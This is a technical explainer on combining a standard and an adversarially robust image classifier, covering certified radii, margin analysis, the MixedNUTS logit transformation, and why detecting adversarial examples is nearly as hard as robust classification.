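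Under an alteration of size r, h's probability for its predicted class y falls by at most L_y · r, and its probability for another class i rises by at most L_i · r. The gap between them therefore stays at or above

p_y(h) − p_i(h) − (L_y + L_i) · r

where the probabilities are those for the original image. The lemma applies as long as this is at least (1 − α)/α. Solving for r, and taking the smallest result over all other classes, gives the certified radius:

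r = min over i ≠ y of [p_y(h) − p_i(h) − (1 − α)/α] / (L_y + L_i)

At α = 1 this is the usual radius for h alone. If every class has the same constant, mixing shortens the radius by the same absolute amount for every image, so images with small margins lose the largest fraction of their radius. At α = 0.8, an image with a clean margin of 0.85 keeps 71% of its radius, one with a margin of 0.45 keeps 44%, and one with a margin of 0.25 or less has no certified radius. The formula holds for any norm if the constants are defined for the same norm.

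Neural networks trained by TRADES or ordinary adversarial training rarely come with useful proven Lipschitz constants. In the adaptive smoothing paper, Bai and colleagues estimated one for a TRADES network on CIFAR-10 by using PGD to search for the largest changes in probability. Their estimate averaged 3.986 within a maximum-norm radius of 8/255, which allows a change of about 0.125 per class. If the probabilities of the predicted class and the runner-up each moved that far toward the other, a clean margin of 0.50 would be enough for the mixture to keep its prediction at α = 0.8.

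That estimate is probably too favourable for this purpose. It averages over all ten classes, most of which have probabilities near zero that hardly change, but the lemma depends on the predicted class and the second most likely one. PGD may also miss the largest changes, so the estimate is not a certificate.

### Mixing with a randomized smoothing model

Randomized smoothing offers a proven guarantee for large networks. The smoothed model's probabilities are averages over many copies of the image with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the first tight guarantee for this method, which covers alterations measured by the ℓ₂ norm. In terms of averaged probabilities, the certified radius is

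(σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p_y) − Φ⁻¹(p_y′)]

Here y′ is the runner-up and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. For a mixture, Bai and colleagues proved the radius

(σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(α · p_y) − Φ⁻¹(α · p_y′ + 1 − α)]

This replaces h's probabilities with the mixture's worst case, where g assigns probability 0 to the predicted class and 1 to the runner-up. The proof builds an artificial classifier with these worst-case values and smooths it, then uses the fact that Φ⁻¹ of any smoothed output between 0 and 1 changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance.

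The closed form is convenient but looser than necessary. The same fact applies directly to h's own probabilities, and it shows that the lemma's condition holds for every r that satisfies

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_y) − r/σ) − Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_y′) + r/σ) ≥ (1 − α)/α

Suppose σ is 0.5, h gives its top two classes 0.90 and 0.05, and α is 0.8. The radii are then as follows.

| Method of certification | h alone | Mixture |
|---|---|---|
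| Lipschitz constant | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| Smoothing, closed form | 0.73 | 0.32 |
| Smoothing, direct condition | 0.73 | 0.57 |

In this example, most of the apparent loss from mixing comes from using the closed form. The direct condition has no equally simple formula for r, but a computer can solve it quickly.

### What the certified experiments found

Smoothing a model with stronger noise enlarges its certified radii but lowers its clean accuracy. Mixing in a standard model can restore the clean accuracy, so Bai and colleagues asked whether the mixture is better than using less noise. On CIFAR-10, they paired strongly smoothed models with a standard ConvNeXt-T with 97.25% clean accuracy. They compared each mixture with a single model smoothed with weaker noise, choosing α so that both had the same clean accuracy. Each smoothed prediction was an average over 10,000 noisy copies of the input.

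With the Lipschitz bound, the mixture certified more images than the single model at large radii but fewer at small ones. The radius at which the mixture overtook the single model depended on α and σ, so a user who cares about one particular radius can tune the mixture for it without losing clean accuracy. With the smoothing bound, both classifiers' certified radii grew, but the single model could certify more images than the mixture.

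The smoothing comparison matters more in practice, because anyone who has a smoothed model would use its stronger guarantee. Bai and colleagues suggest that smoothed models are often correct but have low confidence at large radii, so they work poorly with a method that needs a margin. That is plausible, but their comparison used the closed form, which puts the mixture at a disadvantage. The direct condition would narrow the gap, but the size of the improvement on real images is unknown.

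A better bound also could not certify the images that h gets wrong and g corrects, because the certificates protect only h's prediction. The mixture has its full clean accuracy at radius zero, but its certified accuracy drops immediately at any larger radius. So none of the clean accuracy that g adds is guaranteed, even against tiny alterations.

Since the certificates don't depend on g, the adaptive smoothing paper replaced g's probabilities with a 1 for its predicted class and 0 for the rest. This gives g, the more accurate model, as much influence as possible on clean images without reducing any certified radius. The extra computation is negligible because g adds one pass to the thousands that smoothing already needs.

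Later certified work has moved away from a single noise level. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses one smoothed model to choose a noise level for each image and a second to classify the image at that level. It reports relative gains in certified accuracy of 15.6%, 20.0% and 15.7% at ℓ₂ radii of 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0. Both models use smoothing, so the method doesn't depend on a non-robust component.

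### How accuracy changes with the mixing weight

Fixed-weight mixing is mainly used with adversarially trained models, whose robustness researchers can measure but not prove. Bai and colleagues examined two ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, one trained on clean images and the other on images attacked with 20-step PGD. Their separate accuracies, with attacks at ε = 8/255, are as follows.

| Model | Clean | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack |
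|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, g | 95.28% | 0.10% | 0.00% |
| Robust, h | 83.53% | 44.17% | 40.75% |

The experiments varied α, the weight on the adversarially trained classifier h, from 0 (only the standard classifier g) to 1 (only h). Each mixture was attacked in three ways, using the gradients of g, of h or of the whole mixture. As α rose, clean accuracy fell from g's level to h's. Accuracy under the attack on the whole mixture stayed near zero until α approached 0.5, then quickly rose above 30%, about two-thirds of what h achieves alone under attack. Beyond that point, clean accuracy declined much more slowly than accuracy under attack had risen.

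The lemma explains the jump in robust accuracy. When α is just below 1/2, an attack that makes g almost fully confident in a wrong class outweighs even a fully confident h. At α = 0.55, h determines the prediction whenever its margin is above 0.82. A sharp rise therefore requires h to have large margins on many of the attacked images it classifies correctly, and the measured margins confirm that it does. If h's margins had been small, robust accuracy would have recovered only near α = 1, where g has too little weight to help on clean images.

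The attacks on the separate models test for gradient masking. If the mixture only seemed robust because its gradients were masked, an attack computed on g or h alone might succeed against it where the direct attack failed. Above α = 0.55, neither transferred attack lowered accuracy more than the direct attack did. The attack on h became less harmful as g's share grew, because changes designed to mislead h often don't change g's prediction.

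Across the three pairs used to choose R_i, a suitable α halved h's clean error rate while keeping 80% of its accuracy under PGD. For an h like the one in the table, that would mean gaining about 8 points of clean accuracy, to reach about 92%, and losing about 9 points of robust accuracy, to reach about 35%. Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on the application.

A stronger robust model loses less accuracy under attack when it is averaged with a standard one. In the adaptive smoothing paper, Bai and colleagues paired the same standard ResNet-18 with the TRADES network trained at β = 6, whose clean accuracy is 84.92%. With α fixed at a value tuned to give 90% clean accuracy, the mixture was 52.6% accurate under 20-step PGD.

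All these experiments use CIFAR-10. Bai and colleagues expect mixing to help more on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, where the gap in clean accuracy is larger.

### Comparison with TRADES, IAAT and PLS

The adaptive smoothing paper compares mixtures with single networks trained for a similar balance between clean and robust accuracy. This comparison is missing for soups of standard and robust models.

Bai and colleagues trained WideResNet-34-10 networks by TRADES with β set to 0, 0.1 and 0.3, and used the released network for β = 6. They then mixed the β = 0 network (g), which amounts to a standard classifier, with the β = 6 network (h). At each end of the weight range, the mixture is identical to one of these two networks. Between the ends, the mixtures had clearly higher accuracy under 20-step PGD than TRADES networks with the same clean accuracy.

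The result is good evidence that mixing gives a better trade-off between clean and robust accuracy than TRADES does. However, only two TRADES networks lie between the ends of the TRADES curve, so its exact shape is uncertain. Each mixture also runs two networks, each the same size as the single network it is compared with, so a TRADES network with twice the computation might close some of the gap.

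Two other training methods did better than TRADES. *Instance Adaptive Adversarial Training* (IAAT) gives each training image its own attack radius, so that images near a class boundary don't have to withstand the full attack. Bai and colleagues trained an IAAT network with the same architecture, and it reached 89.19% clean accuracy and 53.73% under PGD. The mixture's curve passes through the same point. *Properly Learned Smoothening* (PLS) averages a network's weights over the course of training and trains it towards softened versions of other networks' outputs. Bai and colleagues used PLS's published accuracy for their comparison and found that its trade-off was also similar to the mixture's.

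At these points, mixing only matches the best specialised training, but it is more flexible. A user can lower α to move the same pair of models to about 92.5% clean and 50% robust accuracy, whereas IAAT and PLS each provide a single fixed balance. Bai and colleagues count this as an improvement on IAAT because the clean error rate falls by 31%. But they did not train an IAAT network for that balance, and one might do equally well.

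Swapping in a better component can also improve a mixture. When Bai and colleagues replaced the β = 0 network with a ConvNeXt-T of similar size and higher clean accuracy, the whole trade-off curve improved with no further training. An IAAT network could also serve as h. However, the comparison under PGD provides little evidence about the strongest attacks, and the mixtures in it were not tested against AutoAttack.

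### Training the two models as a pair

*Optimizing Robustness and Accuracy in Mixture of Experts* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reuses the fixed-weight formula to average a standard mixture of experts with a robust one. A *mixture of experts* is a network in which a small router sets how much each of several subnetworks, called experts, contributes to the answer. The paper keeps α at 0.5 or above and derives a certified bound for the pair.

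They then trained the two networks jointly, alternating between them, and reported higher clean and robust accuracy than with separately trained models. A method that requires joint training can no longer combine any two already trained classifiers, which was the original appeal of averaging outputs.

Their measurements also show that PGD can overstate the robustness of such models. On CIFAR-10, a mixture of four ResNet-18 experts trained only on clean images kept 52.54% accuracy under 50-step PGD, but only 14.25% under AutoAttack.

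## Why does the robust model's confidence decide how well mixing works?

By the margin lemma, the mixture predicts the same class as h wherever h's margin exceeds (1 − α)/α. Mixing therefore works well only if h has larger margins on attacked images it gets right than on clean images it gets wrong.

### Margins measured on CIFAR-10

In the adaptive smoothing paper, Bai and colleagues measured the margins of the two ResNet-18 networks from their fixed-weight experiments, attacking each separately. The average margins were as follows.

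| Images | Standard model, g | Robust model, h |
|---|---|---|
| Clean, classified correctly | 0.982 | 0.854 |
| Clean, misclassified | 0.698 | 0.434 |
| Under AutoAttack, classified correctly | (none) | 0.774 |
| Under AutoAttack, misclassified | 0.986 | 0.553 |

The most important averages for h are 0.774 and 0.434. The medians, 0.933 and 0.378, are even further apart because a minority of unusual images pulls the averages together.

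A rough calculation shows the effect of this difference. It assumes that every image has the average margin and that, when the models disagree, each one's choice is the other's runner-up. On a clean image that only g gets right, g contributes (1 − α) · 0.982 in favour of the correct class and h contributes α · 0.434 against it, so the mixture is right if α is below 0.69. On an attacked image that only h gets right, h contributes α · 0.774 in favour and g contributes (1 − α) · 0.986 against, so the mixture is right if α is above 0.56. Any α between 0.56 and 0.69 therefore works in both cases. If h's margin were 0.6 on both kinds of image, no value of α would work in both cases.

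The confidence of the standard model, g, doesn't help distinguish attacked images that fool it from clean images it classifies correctly. Its confidence is slightly higher on the attacked images (0.986) than on the clean ones (0.982). The robust model's margin of 0.553 on attacked images that it gets wrong hardly matters, because g usually fails on those images too.

### Confidence in other robust models

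*Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues, 2022) provides independent evidence. It compares 71 robust models from RobustBench with networks of the same architectures trained without adversarial training or extra data. The robust models were consistently less confident in their wrong answers. On clean CIFAR-10 images, their average calibration error (a measure of the mismatch between confidence and accuracy) was 0.19, compared with 0.67 for the standard models.

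The value of 0.67 is too high to be an ordinary average, because a standard network that is almost always confident, and right about 95% of the time, can't be off by two-thirds on a typical image. Grabinski and colleagues' definition allows large mismatches to count more heavily, which may explain the figure.

Their other test, which is closer to what mixing needs, checked how well a model's confidence separates its correct predictions from its wrong ones. On clean images, robust and standard models did about equally well. Under PGD, the robust models' confidence still separated the two, but the standard models' confidence did not and was often higher for wrong answers. Adversarial training therefore seems to keep confidence informative under attack rather than make it more informative in general.

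This test compares right and wrong answers under the same conditions, but mixing depends on how correct answers under attack compare with wrong answers on clean images. In *MixedNUTS*, Bai and colleagues examined robust models from eight sources, with different architectures and training methods. All had larger median margins on correct predictions than on wrong ones, with or without an attack. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the margins on wrong predictions were tiny. More robust models did not have noticeably better margins.

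Two of the robust models that Grabinski and colleagues tested were exceptions to this pattern. One used normalised features and the other was an ensemble of three networks, and each had low confidence in both its correct and incorrect predictions. Their small margins would make them poor choices for mixing with a standard model.

An attacker can also defeat a mixture by lowering h's margin without changing its prediction. *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack* (2025) describes an attack that lowers a model's confidence, in one example to 2.3%, while leaving its prediction correct. The paper argues that adversarial training mainly corrects over-confidence and neglects under-confidence. *CalCErt* (2026) takes a first step towards proving how much an attack can distort the calibration of medical image classifiers.

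### How one-hot outputs turn the mixture into a switch

MixedNUTS adjusts the confidence of both models before averaging their outputs. As in their certified experiments, Bai and colleagues give g a *one-hot* output, with 1 for its predicted class and 0 for the rest. An attack already makes g almost certain of a wrong class, so the extra confidence mainly increases g's influence on clean images.

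Converting g's probabilities to one-hot outputs improves robust accuracy only slightly. On 1,000 CIFAR-100 images, with clean accuracy held at 82.8%, robust accuracy rose from 41.3% to 41.6%, a difference of three images. The more important benefit is that the mixture becomes much easier to analyse.

Let y be the class that h predicts and k the class that g predicts. The mixture's scores are

- α · p_k(h) + (1 − α) for class k
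- α · p_i(h) for every other class i

If y and k are the same, the mixture predicts that class. If they differ, y has the highest score among the classes other than k, because h gives it the highest probability. The mixture therefore predicts y only if α · p_y(h) > α · p_k(h) + (1 − α), which means

p_y(h) − p_k(h) > (1 − α)/α

The average predicts h's class when h gives that class a probability more than (1 − α)/α higher than it gives g's class, k. Otherwise it predicts k. Unlike an average of ordinary probabilities, it can never predict a third class.

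At α = 0.8, for example, the threshold is 0.25. If h gives 0.50 to "cat", 0.30 to "dog" and 0.20 to "horse", and g predicts "dog", the gap is 0.20 and the mixture predicts "dog". If g predicts "horse", the gap is 0.30 and the mixture predicts "cat". The gap equals h's margin only when g predicts h's runner-up. If g predicts a lower-ranked class, the gap is larger, so the mixture is more likely to keep h's prediction. *MixedNUTS* ignores this difference in its proof linking margins to clean accuracy and treats the margin alone as decisive.

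One-hot outputs also make the mixture harder to test, because they don't change smoothly with the image and so provide no useful gradient. Bai and colleagues therefore tested MixedNUTS with versions of AutoAttack that work around the one-hot step. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) found a related problem in text classifiers, where extreme confidence disrupted the search for attacks and made the classifiers look more robust even when their predictions had not changed.

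### Setting the threshold is a detection problem

A perfect switch would follow h on every attacked image that h gets right, and g on every clean image that h gets wrong and g gets right. The actual switch uses only the two models' outputs, so it makes two kinds of error. If an attack pushes h's gap below the threshold, g's wrong answer replaces h's correct one, and the mixture loses robustness. If h is too confident in a mistake on a clean image, the mixture keeps the mistake even when g is right, and gains less clean accuracy than it could.

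Raising the threshold makes the first error more common and the second less common. MixedNUTS caps the first error's rate and makes the second's as small as possible. On CIFAR-100, it allowed 1.5% of the attacked images that h gets right to fall below the threshold. With that limit, half of h's clean errors still had margins above the threshold, so g could not correct them.

Reducing both error rates at once requires separating the two groups of images better. A transformation of the margins helps only if it changes the order of the images, so that more of h's clean errors rank below the attacked images that h gets right. Stretching or shrinking all margins by one common rule preserves the order, so the threshold would move with the margins and every image would stay on the same side of it.

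*RAT* (2025) finds misclassified images by ranking them by *robust radius* instead of probability. The robust radius is how far an image can move before the model's prediction changes. The paper reports better results than a baseline on many benchmarks. This score may suit mixing less well, because an attack usually moves an image towards a decision boundary. An attacked image that h still gets right could therefore have a small radius, just like a clean image that h gets wrong.

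### How MixedNUTS reshapes the robust model's logits

MixedNUTS changes the order by transforming h's logits before the softmax, in four steps:

1. *Normalise.* Subtract the average of the image's logits and divide by their standard deviation.
2. *Shift and clamp.* Add a constant c, which is negative in practice, and apply GELU, a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers nearly unchanged and brings negative ones close to zero.
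3. *Raise to a power.* Raise the size of each result to the power p, keeping its sign. With p above 1, this shrinks small values and enlarges large ones.
4. *Scale.* Multiply everything by a constant s.

In symbols, with LN for the normalisation, the new logits are

u = GELU(LN(h(x)) + c)

new logits = s · sgn(u) · |u|^p

Normalisation alone can reorder images. Bai and colleagues give an example with two sets of three logits, and calculating their margins shows the effect.

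| Original logits | Margin | Normalised logits | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 1, 1.1 | 0.035 | −1.22, 0, 1.22 | 0.51 |
| −2, 1, 1.1 | 0.049 | −1.41, 0.67, 0.74 | 0.033 |

The first image has evenly spaced logits that are all close together. In the second, the top two logits are close and the third is far lower. The second image has the larger margin before normalisation and the smaller one after it. Bai and colleagues expect the second pattern to be more common when h is wrong, which would make the new order better. On ImageNet, they compute the average and standard deviation from only the 250 highest logits, because the hundreds of very unlikely classes would otherwise distort both.

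The remaining steps widen the difference. With the values fitted for CIFAR-100 (c = −2.14, p = 3.57 and s = 0.612), any normalised logit below 2.14 ends up within about 0.001 of zero. Suppose the two highest normalised logits are 4 and 3 for one image and 3 and 2.8 for another, and the other 98 classes are below 2.14 in both.

| Two highest normalised logits | After the transformation | Margin |
|---|---|---|
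| 4 and 3 | 5.0 and 0.16 | 0.60 |
| 3 and 2.8 | 0.16 and 0.05 | 0.0013 |

The fitted α for CIFAR-100 is 0.986, which gives a threshold of 0.014. The robust model's confidence margin on the first image is well above this threshold, so the mixed classifier keeps the robust model's prediction. The margin on the second image is below it, so the standard model g determines the result.

This example also explains why the fitted mixing weights on h are so close to 1 (0.999 for CIFAR-10, 0.986 for CIFAR-100 and 0.997 for ImageNet). The transformation makes h's class probabilities nearly equal when its confidence is low, so a weight of 1.4% or less on g is enough to determine the prediction. In MixedNUTS, α can therefore no longer be read as the degree of trust in h.

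On 1,000 CIFAR-100 images, the mixture had 77.6% clean and 39.9% robust accuracy without the transformation, 77.9% and 40.4% with GELU alone, and 82.8% and 41.6% with the full transformation and fitted values. Most of the benefit doesn't depend on the GELU clamp. The best fit left 50.4% of h's clean errors above the threshold without a clamp and 50.0% with GELU. But the fit without a clamp needed a power of 10.5 instead of 3.57, and such high powers can cause numerical problems.

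### Fitting the four numbers

The three constants and α come from an optimisation problem with two parts:

- Minimise the share of h's clean errors whose margin is at least (1 − α)/α.
- Keep the margin at or above (1 − α)/α on at least a share β of the attacked images that h gets right.

The user chooses β, which sets how much of h's robustness the mixture should keep. Bai and colleagues used 98.5% for the CIFAR datasets and 99% for ImageNet. The fitting involves only h, so a user can replace g with a better standard model without refitting.

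Solving it requires h's margins on attacked images that it still classifies correctly. AutoAttack doesn't normally provide these, because it is built to change predictions and doesn't return the altered image when it fails. Bai and colleagues therefore wrote a *minimum-margin* version, which runs AutoAttack's two forms of AutoPGD, records h's margin at every step and returns the altered image with the lowest margin. It leaves out FAB and Square Attack, which are much slower and rarely succeeded where AutoPGD had failed.

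The fitting then proceeds as follows:

1. Save h's normalised logits for the clean images that it misclassifies.
2. Run the minimum-margin attack on h with normalised logits, and save the logits of the attacked images that it still gets right.
3. Try eight values each of s, p and c, which makes 512 combinations. For each one, transform both sets of logits and compute the margins.
4. Find the margin q that a share β of the attacked images reach or exceed, and set α = 1/(1 + q), so that the threshold (1 − α)/α equals q.
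5. Calculate the share of clean errors with margins of at least q, and keep the combination for which it is lowest.

A lower α always gives g more opportunity to correct clean errors, so the best α is the lowest one that still meets the robustness requirement, and there is no need to search over it. The attack takes nearly all the computing time, while the search takes less than ten seconds on a laptop. To shift the balance towards clean or robust accuracy, a user changes β and repeats only the search.

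The method saves time by attacking h once, before the transformation, instead of once for each of the 512 combinations. However, the alteration that minimises the normalised margin may not minimise the transformed margin. Bai and colleagues checked this on CIFAR-100 by attacking the transformed model directly. With the new attacked images, the share of clean errors above the required threshold rose from 50.0% to 66.7%. The original fit had therefore underestimated how far an attack could lower h's margins, and its threshold was too high to guarantee the chosen β.

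The threshold also depends on very few images. Of 1,000 CIFAR-100 images, about 430 are still classified correctly under attack, and 1.5% of those is about six. With 300 images, the mixture's accuracies stayed close to the original ones, at 83.0% clean and 41.5% robust. With 100 images, they moved to 85.1% and 39.5%, which is unsurprising because 1.5% of 43 images is less than one.

On CIFAR-10, the fitted values of s, p and c all lie at the edge of the range searched, so a wider search might find a better combination, although Bai and colleagues advise against very large powers.

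### Results on three datasets

Bai and colleagues applied MixedNUTS to the three pairs of models described at the start. They measured the mixtures' robust accuracy with adapted versions of AutoAttack at the usual radii.

| Dataset | Model | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Robust model alone | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| | MixedNUTS | 95.19% | 69.71% |
| CIFAR-100 | Robust model alone | 75.22% | 42.67% |
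| | MixedNUTS | 83.08% | 41.80% |
| ImageNet | Robust model alone | 78.92% | 59.56% |
| | MixedNUTS | 81.48% | 58.50% |

The trade-off is most favourable on CIFAR-100, where the mixture gains 7.86 points of clean accuracy and loses 0.87 points of robust accuracy. The other two datasets show smaller gains and larger losses, with a gain of 2.56 and a loss of 1.06 on ImageNet, and a gain of 1.92 and a loss of 1.36 on CIFAR-10.

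Bai and colleagues prefer to compare relative changes in error rates. They report that the relative reduction in clean errors is 6 to 21 times the relative increase in robust errors, although their ImageNet figures give a ratio of only 4.6. Relative changes make the tradeoff look better because robust models make few mistakes on clean images and many under attack. On CIFAR-10, where the ratio is about 6, mixing gives 192 more correct answers on 10,000 clean images and 136 fewer on 10,000 attacked ones.

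The mixtures kept 98.1%, 98.0% and 98.2% of h's robust accuracy on the three datasets, slightly below the targets of 98.5%, 98.5% and 99%. The fitting procedure would cause such a shortfall if it underestimated the attack.

*MixedNUTS* also addresses a weakness in the earlier comparison with TRADES, where each mixture used twice as much computation as the single network. Bai and colleagues trained a larger TRADES network to match the mixture's size and computation, and it was no better than the original. They suspect that the original training schedule didn't suit the larger network, so the result shows that extra size isn't enough by itself, but a well-tuned larger network might still do better. On a sample of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, MixedNUTS had a better trade-off than both TRADES and ordinary fixed-weight mixing.

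### Where the clean gain comes from

The switch makes it possible to estimate the gain in clean accuracy from properties of the two models. This calculation does not appear in *MixedNUTS*, but it follows from the assumptions made there:

clean gain ≈ (clean accuracy of g − clean accuracy of h) × share of h's clean errors below the threshold

The first factor is the share of images on which g could correct h. The second is the share of those corrections that the switch lets through.

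On CIFAR-100, the standard model is 16.16 points more accurate, and half of h's clean errors lie below the threshold. The estimated gain is 16.16 × 0.50 ≈ 8.1 points, close to the measured 7.86. On CIFAR-10, the difference is 5.23 points. The only published share of errors below the threshold, 32.9%, is for a ResNet-18, a smaller robust network than the one in the main experiment. The resulting estimate of 5.23 × 0.329 ≈ 1.7 points is therefore only a rough check against the measured gain of 1.92. No share is available for ImageNet, but the measured gain of 2.56 points out of a possible 7.26 implies about 35%.

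The estimate depends on four assumptions:

- Whenever h is right about a clean image, g is right too. If g is sometimes wrong where h is right, there are more errors of h's for g to correct than the first factor suggests, but g can also overrule some of h's correct answers.
- The transformation doesn't change h's predictions. This is nearly exact, since h's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell only from 93.27% to 93.25% and did not change on the other two datasets.
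- The size of h's margin on a misclassified image is unrelated to whether g is right. In practice, an image that makes h confidently wrong may be misleading or mislabelled, and g may also get it wrong. More of the useful corrections would then lie below the threshold, and the gain would be larger than estimated.
- The correct class is h's runner-up. When it isn't, h is harder to overrule than its margin suggests, and the gain is smaller than estimated.

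The last two errors work in opposite directions, which may partly explain why the CIFAR-100 estimate is so close.

The same formula shows roughly how much the shortcut in the fitting procedure adds to the estimated gain. If Bai and colleagues had set the CIFAR-100 threshold using direct attacks on the transformed model, only 33.3% of h's clean errors would have fallen below it. The estimated gain would have been about 5.4 points instead of 8.1, but the mixed classifier would have kept slightly more of h's robustness.

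The two factors also help in choosing the models. Only g's predicted class matters, so the best g is the most accurate standard model available, whatever its architecture or confidence. On CIFAR-100, each additional point of accuracy in g should add about half a point to the mixture. Choosing h is harder because a model with slightly lower robust accuracy may make a better partner if its margins separate the two groups more clearly. Bai and colleagues recommend comparing candidates by the share of images on which they withstand attack with some margin.

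## Can a network learn how far to trust each model on a given input?

A fixed mixing weight α sets the same threshold for every image, but some images need a different one. Suppose each model's choice is the other's runner-up. If h misclassifies a clean image with a margin of 0.7 and g classifies it correctly with a margin of 0.98, the mixture is right only when α is below 0.58. If h classifies an attacked image correctly with a margin of 0.5 and g misclassifies it with a margin of 0.99, α must be above 0.66. No single weight works for both images, but a rule that chose 0.5 for the clean image and 0.8 for the attacked one would classify both correctly.

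Bai and colleagues introduced adaptive smoothing in 2023 and published it in a journal in August 2024. It replaces the fixed weight with a function α(x) that the mixing network computes from the image. They kept α(x) deterministic because defences that use randomness are hard to test properly.

### The best weight depends on the attacker's target

A mixture should rely on g for clean images and for images altered to fool only h, and on h for images altered to fool g.

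An attacker can also target a mixture of the two. Bai and colleagues used 20-step PGD to attack mixtures of their standard and adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks for CIFAR-10, varying the mixing weight that the attack assumed. They ran g and h separately on the altered images. The robust model h was more accurate when the assumed weight was at most 0.9967, and g was more accurate above that.

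The crossover is so close to 1 because an attack on almost any mixture has to mislead g. The network should therefore nearly always trust h on images attacked this way. Exceptions matter less when the attacker knows the whole system than when the attacker has only a copy of h and hopes that changes that fool it will also fool the mixture. Apart from that case, choosing α(x) is a matter of telling clean images from attacked ones.

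### A weight that would remove the trade-off

Bai and colleagues prove that some function α(x) makes the mixture at least as accurate as the better of g and h, on clean images and under any alterations up to the attack radius ε. Their theorem assumes that no point lies within ε of two images from different classes. For the maximum norm and ε = 8/255, this means that any two images from different classes differ by more than 16/255 in at least one pixel value.

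The proof constructs the function directly:

α(x) = 0 if g classifies x correctly, and 1 otherwise

The assumption ensures that every altered image has only one correct class, so the rule is never ambiguous. The mixture copies g where α(x) is 0, which is where g is right, and copies h where α(x) is 1. It is therefore right wherever at least one of the two models is, which makes it at least as accurate as g on clean images and at least as accurate as h under attack. Knowing the rule doesn't help an attacker, because the argument holds separately at every point within the radius.

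However, the rule uses the correct class, which is what a classifier has to work out. With only two classes, computing α(x) is the same problem as classifying the image, because the answer is g's class if α(x) is 0 and the other class if it is 1. Anyone who could compute this α(x) would already have a perfect classifier for every image within the attack radius and would not need h. With more classes, α(x) shows only whether g is wrong, but that is still a lot to know about an image that an attacker has chosen.

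The theorem thus shows that the averaging formula doesn't prevent a mixture from having both accuracies. It doesn't show that a network can learn the required weights from examples. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that a function that produces these weights can be hard to find, but point out that a network doesn't have to reproduce the all-or-nothing rule. Even a constant weight improves the trade-off, so a network that adjusts the weight roughly in the right direction could still help.

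### Detectors for attacked images

Researchers had tried to recognise attacked images long before anyone used the idea for mixing. Bai and colleagues adapted a design from *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* (Metzen, Genewein and colleagues, 2017). Metzen and colleagues train a classifier as usual, freeze its weights, and generate an attacked version of every training image. A small network branches off one of the classifier's layers and learns to tell the originals from the attacked versions. It outputs an estimated probability that the input is an attack.

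Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers and bypassed all of them. They rebuilt this detector for CIFAR-10 and confirmed that it caught 99% of images altered by simple attacks. Against a stronger attack that was not designed to evade it, the best version they could train caught 81% and wrongly flagged 28% of clean images.

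They then attacked the classifier and the detector together. With Z₁, …, Z₁₀ for the classifier's logits and D for the detector's, they added an eleventh class, "attacked", with the score

(D + 1) · max(Z₁, …, Z₁₀)

D is positive when the detector classifies the image as an attack. The eleventh score is then the highest, provided the largest logit is positive. When D is negative, one of the ordinary classes has the highest score. An attacker who makes this eleven-class classifier predict a chosen wrong class among the original ten has therefore fooled both networks. The attack completely defeated the detector. It needed changes 34% larger on average than those needed against the undefended classifier, but the altered images looked identical to the originals. Carlini and Wagner found that, of all ten methods, detectors built from a second neural network were the least effective.

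This result is limited as evidence about mixing because Carlini and Wagner trained their copy on attacks against the classifier, not on attacks that also tried to evade the detector. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, reports that Metzen and colleagues had also trained detectors on such attacks. It adds that a similar detector trained on attacks of one size could miss attacks of another, especially smaller ones.

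### Why robust detection is nearly as hard as robust classification

A better training set might produce a better detector, but Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that there is a price for success. The proof concerns classifiers that can either name a class or reject the input. Such a classifier is robust on an image if it classifies the clean image correctly and, for every alteration of size ε or less, either gives the correct class or rejects. Tramèr shows how to turn it into an ordinary classifier, with no option to reject, that is robust on the same images at radius ε/2:

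1. Run the original classifier on the input. If it names a class, answer with that class.
2. If it rejects, search all images within ε/2 of the input for one that it accepts, and answer with that image's class.
3. If there is no such image, guess.

Suppose an attacked image lies within ε/2 of its original. The original is an accepted image within the search range, so the search always finds an accepted image. Any image it finds lies within ε/2 + ε/2 = ε of the original, where the classifier never accepts a wrong class, so the answer is correct. Conversely, a classifier that is robust at ε/2 yields a detector that is robust at ε, although the detector's clean accuracy is only as high as the classifier's robust accuracy.

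For a neural network, step 2 is an intractable search, so the resulting classifier can't be used in practice. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a practical detector whose matching classifier is impractical. Tramèr argues that such a detector would still be surprising, because the construction needs no extra training data, and data seems to limit robust classifiers more than computation does. Adversarial training can already produce classifiers that label every attacked CIFAR-10 *training* image correctly, but they still mislabel many attacked test images.

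Tramèr used the result to check claims for 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the reported accuracy implied a classifier far more robust than any known. For example, one CIFAR-10 detector had a claimed robust accuracy of 75% at an ℓ₂ radius of 2.9. This implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at 1.45, where the best known figure was 30%. Most of the 14 had never been tested against an attack designed to evade them. Results backed by proofs instead of attacks agreed closely with the theorem. The best certified classifier covered 39% of CIFAR-10 images at 4/255, and a certified detector covered 37% at 8/255.

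The same check applies to the ideal α(x) above. A system that answers with g's class when α(x) is 0 and rejects the input when it is 1 never accepts a wrong answer, so it is robust on every image that g classifies correctly when clean. The CIFAR-10 standard model in Bai and colleagues' strongest mixture classifies 98.5% of clean images correctly, so the system would be robust on that share of images at 8/255. Tramèr's construction would turn it into a classifier with 98.5% robust accuracy at 4/255, while the best figure Tramèr cites for that radius, without extra training data, is about 79%. A network that learned the ideal rule would therefore be a very large advance in robust classification.

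### How much detection a mixture needs

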